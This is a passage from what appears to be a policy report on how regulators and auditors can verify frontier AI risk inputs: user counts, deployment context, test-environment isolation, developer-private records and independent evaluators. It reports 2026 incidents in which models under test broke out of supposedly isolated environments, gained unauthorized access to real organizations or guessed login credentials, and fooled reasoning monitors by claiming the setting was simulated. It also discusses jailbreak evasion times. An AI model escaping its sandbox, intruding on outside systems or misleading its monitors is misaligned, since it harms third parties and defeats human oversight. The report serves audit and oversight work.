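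- The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have been offered it.
- It also considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

Passing 10,000 business users doesn't classify a model automatically. It establishes only one criterion, which the Commission weighs with the others.

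A count of registered users is easier to audit than the DSA's count, because the company has a list of them. But a developer can lower the registered count by letting people chat without an account. Under the DSA, the court refused to let platforms leave out unregistered visitors.

The Annex's count also covers users of a model, while companies count users of a product. A chatbot may send requests to several models, and customers may reach one model through the developer, a cloud company or another firm's app. It's unclear whether a business with access to a model it never uses should count, although the wording about making the model available suggests it should. The Commission would have to settle this before comparing two developers.

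The EU already has a more detailed template in the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. An annex sets out how to count active end users and active business users for each type of service, and makes the company responsible for "the best approximation possible" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). That law also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users, but counts those active during a year.

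The Commission is not known to have designated any model under Annex XIII on the basis of its users. It has had little need to, since the largest developers' most advanced models probably pass the computing threshold. The user criteria would matter more for a smaller model with millions of users, but nobody has yet tested them on one.

### Checking the count against money and computing power

Billing records are the best place for an auditor to start, because financial auditors already examine revenue. Suppose a developer reports that business customers used 40 trillion tokens in a month, at an average price of $2.50 per million. That should bring in $100 million. If the accounts show $130 million, the developer either sold about 12 trillion more tokens than it reported or charged an average of $3.25 per million. The auditor can find out which by checking a sample of invoices and discounts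 against the usage logs.

Subscriptions work the same way. Revenue of $600 million a month at $20 each implies about 30 million subscribers, before adjusting for discounts and refunds. But if the service has 500 million users in total, billing records cover only 6% of them, because free users leave none. A novice who plans an attack has little reason to pay unless the paid version is much more capable.

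An auditor can check free use against computing power instead. Cloud companies know how many chips a developer rents and for how long, and Ansari cites a proposal that they should act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. If 10,000 rented chips can each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they could produce about 26 trillion tokens in a 30-day month. A developer that reports only 5 trillion should be able to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time. The reason may be innocent, since chips also train models or stand idle, and their speed varies with the model and the length of the requests. The check would therefore catch only large discrepancies. It also needs a separate source of records when the developer owns its data centres.

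Auditors should also compare the user numbers a company gives to different audiences. Zalando and Stripchat gave the Commission low figures, while a company that wants investors or advertisers has reason to announce a high one. A regulator could require the company to start from its announced number and subtract users in other regions, users of other products and duplicates until it reaches the number it gave the regulator. An auditor could then check each subtraction against the logs.

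### Estimates from outside

Researchers can estimate user numbers without the developer's help, either from surveys or from panels of people who let a firm record their app and web use. The sampling error is small. If 30% of a random panel of 20,000 EU adults used a chatbot last month, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With roughly 370 million adults in the EU, that gives about 111 million users, plus or minus 2.4 million.

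Bias is a much bigger worry, because people who agree to share their browsing history may use AI more or less than others, and a panel may not cover work computers. Panels also don't show which model runs inside another company's app. A regulator could estimate the bias by comparing the panel's figure for one service with an audited count, then apply the same correction to similar services. The correction may be wrong for those services if the audited one has an unusual mix of app and office use.

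Panels can't supply the missing estimate of how many users are malicious. If one user in a million is malicious, a panel of 20,000 users has about a 2% chance of including at least one.

### Duplicate accounts, automated use and resellers

One person may have a private account, a work account and a second free account to get around usage limits. If a survey finds an average of 1.25 accounts per user, 500 million active accounts correspond to about 400 million people. Several people may also share an account, and a fraudulent reseller can hide many customers behind one. The accounts in the proxy network that Anthropic described could represent one business or many thousands of users. Ansari's list of threats includes a single user who spreads requests over many accounts, so account counts are unreliable when someone is trying to hide.

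The regulator could ask for separate figures for people and automated requests. The DSA's user count leaves out bots because it is meant to measure how many people a service reaches. A risk model should include bots' requests, since software working for one attacker could send more harmful requests than thousands of ordinary users. Separating the two is harder for business customers, because a shop's chatbot sends its requests through software even when a person typed each question.

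The regulator could require a developer's large business customers to report how many monthly users they have, with an auditor checking a sample. Where a customer doesn't report, its token use gives a rough estimate. A customer that uses 50 billion tokens a month has about a million users if each uses 50,000, but only 100,000 if each uses 500,000. Auditors can start with the customers that use the most tokens, since a few of them may account for most of the users the developer can't see.

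## Checking where and how the model is deployed

A user count doesn't show what the model is connected to or what people use it for. That is its deployment context, which is too broad to check as a single value, so a regulator has to divide it into parts:

| Part | What an outsider can see | What needs records or an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Public or internal use | Products on sale and the models they name | Models that only staff use, and what for |
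| Tools and network access | What a public product can reach from a tester's account | Tools given to internal agents; whether a test environment can reach the internet |
| Autonomy and length of runs | How long a public agent works before it stops or asks for approval | The longest internal runs, and how often a person approves the model's actions |
| Downstream products | App listings, press releases and suppliers' lists | The full list of business customers and what they have built |
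| Sector | Advertising and public contracts | Which customers use the model in hospitals, banks or power grids |
| Release of the weights | Download pages and licences | Copies given privately to partners |

Internal use is the hardest part to see from outside. Ansari cites a legal analysis that found the EU AI Act covers internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply to a model in daily use. Even the developer may not know about all of its internal use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported in August that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most" other internal uses of agents built on its advanced models, but was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker precautions.

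Finding out more requires people inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

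Outsiders can test whether a public product has internet access. A tester can put up a web page at an address nobody else knows and ask the product to read it. If the page's server records a visit, the product can reach the internet. The result holds only for the type of account tested, because a business customer may have switched on tools that ordinary users don't have.

Run length matters because a model often achieves more when it can try repeatedly, keep notes and use tools. Ansari points out that developers can add capability this way without further training, and that the computing thresholds in current law don't account for it. A capability score from two-hour runs may therefore be too low for a product that can run for 30 hours. A regulator could ask developers how long each product can run and require capability tests at least that long.

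Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice fill in a standard form for each model that covers how they distribute it, its intended uses, and the platforms, software and hardware it depends on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must keep the form current, store it for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also repeat their risk assessment when a model's integration into other systems changes substantially, or when they expect it to. The form records intended uses, so an auditor would still have to find out how customers actually use the model.

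### Downstream products

A company that builds a product on someone else's model knows which tools it has connected but may know little about the model's safeguards, while the developer knows the safeguards but may know little about the tools. Under the Code of Practice, developers must normally send these companies the documentation they need within 14 days. A risk model also needs information from the companies about what they have built. Ansari describes a proposal to start with voluntary guidance for them and duties on the original developers, and to regulate the companies directly only later.

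An auditor can sample the developer's customer list. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, and the auditor asks 200 of them, chosen at random, what their products can do. If six have connected the model to payment systems or industrial equipment, the auditor can estimate that about 3% of all customers, or 300, have done so, with a 95% confidence interval from about 110 to 640. That is accurate enough for a first risk estimate. But customers with something to hide may not answer truthfully, and a random sample could easily miss the one customer that runs a power grid. The auditor should therefore check every known customer in the most sensitive sectors and sample only the rest.

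### Describing use without exposing conversations

Conversation logs would show what people use a model for, but they are full of private information. Anthropic built a system called Clio to summarize them without human readers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as its topic, without private details. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
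2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A model reads examples from each group and gives the group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad categories.

Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no groups with private data remained at the end. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal privacy guarantee, because it produces free text instead of numbers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines attacks that aim to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

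To measure accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good enough to show that programming is a common use. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of a random sample of one million real conversations.

Clio is not accurate enough to measure rare uses. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations concern dangerous biology, and Clio sorts them all into 20 categories, with its 6% of errors spread evenly among the wrong ones. It would correctly place 940 of the 1,000, but it would also put about 3,150 unrelated conversations in the same category. The reported figure would be about four times too high. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, so the figure could be wrong by more or less than this.

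Anthropic's Clio draws its categories from the data instead of a fixed list. This has helped Anthropic find uses it had not expected, including a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But two companies running such systems would get different categories, which a regulator could not compare unless it supplied a common list. The regulator would also need to supply a test set of labelled conversations to measure each company's error rate. Clio also discards small groups, so a handful of attackers would normally disappear from the results. Summaries of this kind are useful for showing the purposes and sectors a model is used for, but nearly useless for counting malicious users.

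The developer also chooses which conversations to analyze. The published Clio results leave out business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses Claude through the API, which is where many of the most autonomous and sensitive uses would be. OpenAI's similar 2025 study of ChatGPT, which used software to classify messages, also covered only consumer accounts. Such exclusions can make a model's use look more harmless than it is, even if the company falsifies nothing.

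An auditor could draw the sample instead. Processing 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic an estimated $48.81, so a million would cost about $490. The analysis could run on the developer's computers. The auditor would choose the period, the types of customer and the questions, and take away only the totals. Contracts that promise business customers confidentiality, or that prevent the developer from storing their data, would still leave gaps. The auditor should report what share of all tokens those gaps represent.

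### The claim that an environment is isolated

Developers test dangerous abilities in environments that are supposed to be isolated from the internet and from any real company's systems. Some safeguards are usually off during these tests, so isolation is often the main protection left. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each found that models under test had reached real outside systems.

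OpenAI's case came first. According to its August report on the incident, agents in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs on July 23 and 24 and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to a total of three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

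The review also missed a case. In August, while collecting records for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had left out. They included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity, though it relied on its own model to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

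The same contractor built the environments for all four of these tests. The July report identifies it as Irregular, a security testing firm. Irregular also ran the tests in which OpenAI found another case, disclosed in early August, and those at Meta and Google. Meta announced its incident on August 5, after Irregular alerted it. In Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Irregular calls the Meta incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported.

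Google's incident happened in May and affected three companies. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Irregular alerted Google at the end of July. Google says it detected the incidents itself that month, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. It confirmed them publicly only on September 18, after the Journal asked. Google argued that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, and that the model had stopped each time it realized the systems were real.

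A regulator can't turn these cases into a failure rate, because nobody has published how many of the test environments that were supposed to be isolated really were. The cases also aren't independent, since one contractor's mistake made several companies' claims false at once. A company with no reported failures may simply not have looked, or not have told anyone. As late as September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

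### What a declaration was worth

If a regulator had required an Anthropic officer to sign a statement in May that the company's test environments were isolated, the officer would probably have signed in good faith. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that internet access was open, and the model's instructions stated that there was none. Penalties for false statements deter lies, but they do little to prevent a mistake that the signer has no reason to suspect. The regulator would therefore have learned almost nothing from the declaration alone.

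Later statements had similar weaknesses. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation it withdrew that interpretation, admitting that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. According to The Record, Irregular announced that there were "no active issues today" while its own audit was still under way. Woodward, a critic quoted there, said the firm's statement gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them.

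A declaration is more useful if it must contain facts that somebody can check. The officer could state who tested the isolation, when, how and for which environments, and promise to report any failure within a few days. An officer who had to give the date of the last test would at least find out if there had never been one.

### What an inspection would add

In the basic inspection, an inspector tries to connect from inside the test environment to a server that the regulator controls. If the connection reaches the server, the environment is not isolated. The inspector repeats this for every machine the model can use, since one open path is enough to break the isolation. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of all internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

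Such a test would very likely have caught the cases that resulted from open internet access, but an inspector would probably have approved the environment in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Robinson (2026), who argues against treating the four incidents as the same kind of escape, explains that this environment had no direct internet access and that the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

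| What went wrong | Signed declaration | Inspection before the test | Monitoring of outgoing connections during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had left internet access open | Sincere but false | Would have found the open path | Would have shown the first connection |
| The models used an unknown flaw to get out | Sincere, and correct about direct access | Would probably have missed the flaw | Would have shown the connection if the monitor covered that route |

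Inspections also go out of date, because engineers constantly build new environments and change old ones. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also let the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and inside a second sealed environment. Hardware attestation could show that the software inside the environment has not changed since the inspection, but it would not detect an open connection elsewhere in the network.

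Monitoring is most reliable when it doesn't depend on the model's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that check its models' written reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed Anthropic's most worrying incident because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A log of outgoing connections isn't affected by what the model claims.

Reading old test records is a poor substitute for either method. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved an attack on a real organization. An auditor who drew runs at random would have to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Checking the environment directly takes far less work and finds the weakness even if no model has yet used it.

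The harm caused by a false claim of isolation depends on the model. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The simulation was designed to elicit such actions, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use. In a separate case in July, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model did the same in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Environments with deliberate internet access therefore need their own checks, including limits on which systems the model may access and a monitor that can stop it.

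### When the weights are public

Inspections and declarations work only for computers that the developer or its contractors control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, which changes three inputs at once.

Once a model's weights are public, access restrictions no longer apply, so the leak rate is 100%. Whoever runs the model can leave out the classifiers, and Ansari notes that further training removes the protections built into the model. An attacker who lacks the skill to do this can download a copy that someone else has altered. The developer also can't monitor users, because copies on private computers send no reports back.

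In the worked example of 200 novices, a 150-hour evasion time and a 10% leak rate gave an uplift of 0.14 successful attacks a year. If the weights were public and anyone could download a copy altered to remove the safeguards, the uplift would be about 22 times as high, close to the 3.06 estimated for a model without safeguards. That assumes the novices can afford to run the model. The largest models need expensive servers, but people can rent these, and compressed versions of smaller models run on ordinary computers.

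Public weights make some other checks easier. The regulator can remove the safeguards itself and run capability tests without the developer's help. It also has a reference copy, which it would lack for a closed model, so it can compare the original's answers with those from companies that host the model online. These hosts can still screen requests and ban users, and the regulator can test those safeguards from ordinary accounts. It can also ask hosts for user numbers. But someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a host that checks identities or keeps logs.

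The public download count is a weak starting point for estimating how many people use copies outside the hosts. Suppose a model shows 2 million downloads, but 90% are automated systems fetching the same files again. The remaining 200,000 downloads would mean 200,000 users if each went to a single hobbyist, or 10 million if each went to an organization where 50 people use the model. The count also misses copies that people pass on privately. Surveys could narrow the range, as could counting the altered versions people have published.

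If a model can be downloaded, it is simpler for a misuse estimate to assume that every attacker who wants the model can get it. The regulator should also choose values that will hold for years, because existing copies keep working after the developer takes down the download page, whereas Anthropic could cut off all users of Fable 5 within hours in June. People can keep improving those copies with better tools and further training, so the capability score from the week of release is likely to become too low.

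## What only the developer knows, and how auditors can reach it

A developer that keeps its model's weights to itself also holds records that no outside test can reproduce. A red team can measure how long the safeguards hold out today, but it can't discover that a researcher sent the developer a working jailbreak last week, or that the developer plans to loosen a classifier next month. Seven kinds of private information affect the risk estimate most:

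| Private information | Why it matters to the estimate | How a developer could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the pre-mitigation model | Sets the chance of success without safeguards, and the standard for grading jailbroken answers | Test a version that still refuses some requests, or give it few attempts and poor tools |
| Classifier thresholds and known misses | Show where an attacker would get through fastest | Report the miss rate on easy examples |
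| Flagged and banned accounts | Show how many bans an attacker would really face | Report the bans but not the flagged accounts that nobody reviewed |
| Response times | Determine how long a leaked jailbreak keeps working | Start the clock late, or report only the typical case |
| Jailbreaks reported in private | Show how easily other people find a way past the safeguards | Rate them as minor, or close them as duplicates |
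| Planned changes | Show how soon today's measurements will be out of date | Invite the auditors just before a change |
| Internal use | Staff may run models with fewer safeguards and more tools than customers get | Count official projects and leave out informal use |

Most of these distortions can occur without the developer lying. A developer that tests its pre-mitigation model with too little effort will report a chance of success that is too low. In the worked example with an evasion time of 150 hours, the 20 most patient attackers each had an 8% chance of success. If the developer estimated 4% from its tests, the estimated uplift would fall from 1.40 to 0.60 successful attacks a year, and no test of the safeguards would reveal the mistake.

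Ban records can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example, 12 bans at 15 hours each raised the evasion time from 40 hours to 220. Suppose the developer's software flags 5,000 accounts a month but its staff can review only 500. An attacker would then face an average of 1.2 bans instead of 12, and the evasion time would be about 58 hours. A red team that adds up the bans it should have received would miss this, because the backlog appears only in the developer's records.

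A developer's response time depends on when it starts counting. If a jailbreak report arrives on March 1, staff confirm it on March 20 and the fix goes live on March 27, the developer can report a response time of seven days or 26 days. A median can also hide a slow fix. If a developer fixes nine jailbreaks in two days each and the tenth in 90, its median is two days, although attackers could have used the tenth for three months.

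Private jailbreak reports are valuable partly because only the developer sees all of them together. If two people independently report the same technique a week apart, the technique is probably easy to find.

### What each level of access adds

The January 2026 proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain influence if audits became standard. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper states.

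| Level | Access | What auditors can catch | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, a switch for the classifiers and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of the safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
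| AAL-2 | Months, with all safeguards removable, samples of logs, records of past incidents and staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable results that the company picked out | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with the weights, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
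| AAL-4 | Continuous, with attested hardware, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Someone with only an ordinary account can measure evasion times and block rates but learns none of the seven private values directly. AAL-1 lets auditors switch off the classifiers, which gets them closer to the pre-mitigation model, but the model's trained refusals remain unless the developer also supplies a version without them.

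An AAL-2 audit would cover most of the items in the table. Thresholds, bans, response times and jailbreak reports all leave traces in logs and incident records, and interviews help auditors interpret those records. For example, an auditor can ask the engineer who last changed a classifier's threshold to walk through the change, then check whether the engineer followed the company's written procedure. Planned changes are harder for auditors to see until AAL-3, when they review major decisions as the company makes them. An AAL-2 audit could also miss internal use that the company has not disclosed.

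The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. Auditors at the first two levels have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which is a large assumption when the company benefits from a low risk estimate.

A regulator can test that assumption with its own contractors. They could report 20 jailbreaks to the developer under ordinary names, and an auditor could later ask for the complete list of reports. If 16 of the 20 are on it, the list is probably about 80% complete, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The auditor can also check the developer's response times against the dates the contractors sent their reports. The same method works for bans, since the contractors know which of their accounts the developer closed. This method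 would not catch a developer that keeps accurate records of outsiders' reports but hides what its own staff discover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

### What the law and the agreements provide

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, examines models under voluntary agreements with five developers. Such tests can use access that ordinary customers lack, but the public may learn little from them. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic told the public CAISI's verdict on the safeguards but gave no figures.

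Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to having independent outside evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk. They also have to assess whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people can get around them. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already on the market, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Otherwise, the company chooses the evaluators. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, whether or not the developer has signed the Code, which could give it access to all seven values.

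Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits, under a law known as SB 315. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies that qualify later get 90 days to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need expertise in the safety of advanced models and must have no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that redacts information must keep the original for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so an investigator could later see what it removed.

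These audits check compliance, but a risk model needs more than that. If a company's safety framework sets no deadline for fixing jailbreaks, the company could take three months to fix each one and still pass. For the Illinois audit to supply inputs to a risk model, a regulator would have to add a list of values for the auditor to verify and define each one.

California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators have considered SB 813, which would have the state approve private organizations to assess developers' safety, and AB 1405, which would require AI auditors to register and follow rules of conduct.

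The only federal arrangement is the White House accord of September 29, 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that it is one page long and does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

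### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic named its first on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

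METR's team followed on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, among its evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR's six staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that they can publish their conclusions without the company's prior approval.

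Anthropic may still redact information such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. The customer data exception could matter a great deal here, because flagged accounts, bans and approved users are all customer data. Totals would rarely identify anyone, so a regulator should make clear that the exception covers names and conversations but doesn't cover totals.

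Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as of October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic disputes that this account describes all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. If that applies to Faculty, the evaluator with the most financial backing has less freedom than METR's team of six. OpenAI says it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

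OpenAI was slower to name its evaluators. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" and promised details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows why evaluators need time as well as access. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days there investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

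### How one review went

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one such review. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. This claim was about capability, but the evidence for it was private, like a ban record or a list of known misses.

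Most of Anthropic's own capability tests had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to the published report, none of the participants believed it could.

METR's reviewers began on March 6. Anthropic gave them its internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of how it had followed up on the answers. They could also put questions to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Two facts emerged that readers of the risk report could not have learned from its summary:

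- Five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted these five, and they then gave lower estimates or explained that they had been thinking of something else. METR received only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but worried that people might feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in a direct conversation.
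- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

METR also objected to the survey's design. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an estimate of 45% would have counted as reassuring evidence. Employees learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a higher risk level. METR criticized the reasoning that followed too, because AI could speed up research dramatically, and create much of the same danger, without fully automating it.

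The reviewers nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but they relied on evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any risky field after months of public use. Given only the original report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed. A regulator that recorded only "reviewer agrees" would miss that the developer's evidence had failed and other evidence had replaced it. No such replacement exists for most of the seven private values.

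The pilot's terms let Anthropic veto the review, but it came out without redactions. METR wrote a second version that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount, but recommended that people read the first.

### What redactions can hide

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Opus 4.6 would deliberately undermine its users or developer. Anthropic's redactions had little influence on the review's conclusions. Reviewers read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They concluded that publishing these would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

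Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions changed this review more than the redacted passages did. For instance, Anthropic had used AI to scan its training environments for ones that rewarded power-seeking. METR learned in correspondence that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that staff had done a basic manual check of those, so it downgraded one of its objections. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all. Monitoring coverage would be a useful input for any risk model, and a company could easily leave it out of a summary.

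Redactions mattered much more in November 2026, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

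In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster too. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator bound to secrecy, who could check METR's reasoning against the full evidence.

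Outside review also remains optional for some documents. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, and the trust that may request an outside review had not requested one (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Eight days after that cut-off, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its models' break-ins at outside organizations.

### Who pays, and who depends on whom

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can drop the ones they dislike. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture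 may well be too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still be reluctant to embarrass a business partner.

METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept model access and usage credits from developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent, because it still needs the company to let it back in. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on OpenAI, but they stood by their findings.

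A legal right of access would remove that pressure, and a levy could remove the dependence on fees. The regulator would collect the money from all developers, assign the auditors and rotate them. An AAL-2 audit of each of the accord's six signatories would cost roughly $6 million or more. That is little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over five years. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that, at its third level, someone other than the audited company pay the auditors.

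### Secrecy, security and skills

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing most of the seven values than to disclosing training methods. A rival can't build a better model by knowing that a competitor takes 26 days to fix a jailbreak or leaves 90% of flagged accounts unreviewed. Planned changes are commercially sensitive, but only until the company announces them.

A list of a classifier's known misses needs more protection because attackers who obtained it would know exactly what to try. Sharing it with auditors adds another place it could leak from, and the reported leak of Mythos Preview came through a contractor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different parts of the material. It also describes trials by Anthropic and UK AISI in which tests ran inside sealed chips that protected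 both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that weren't in public use. An auditor could study the list of known misses on site and take away only an evasion time.

Some precautions under discussion would make the audits worse. According to Reuters' sources, the companies have considered assigning employees to watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Staff are unlikely to speak frankly about a backlog of unreviewed accounts in front of a colleague. The ban would also make it harder for one team to assess every developer in the same way, which a standardized risk model needs. A waiting period between assignments would protect secrets with less harm to the audits.

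Too few people can do this work. Even METR said it lacked expertise in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Many qualified people work for the developers or used to, so a long cooling-off period would leave even fewer available. But counting bans, dating jailbreak reports and tracing changes to a threshold are ordinary audit tasks. A regulator could hire accountants or security auditors for these and save the specialists for red-teaming and tests of the pre-mitigation model.

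### Whistleblowers as a check on the records

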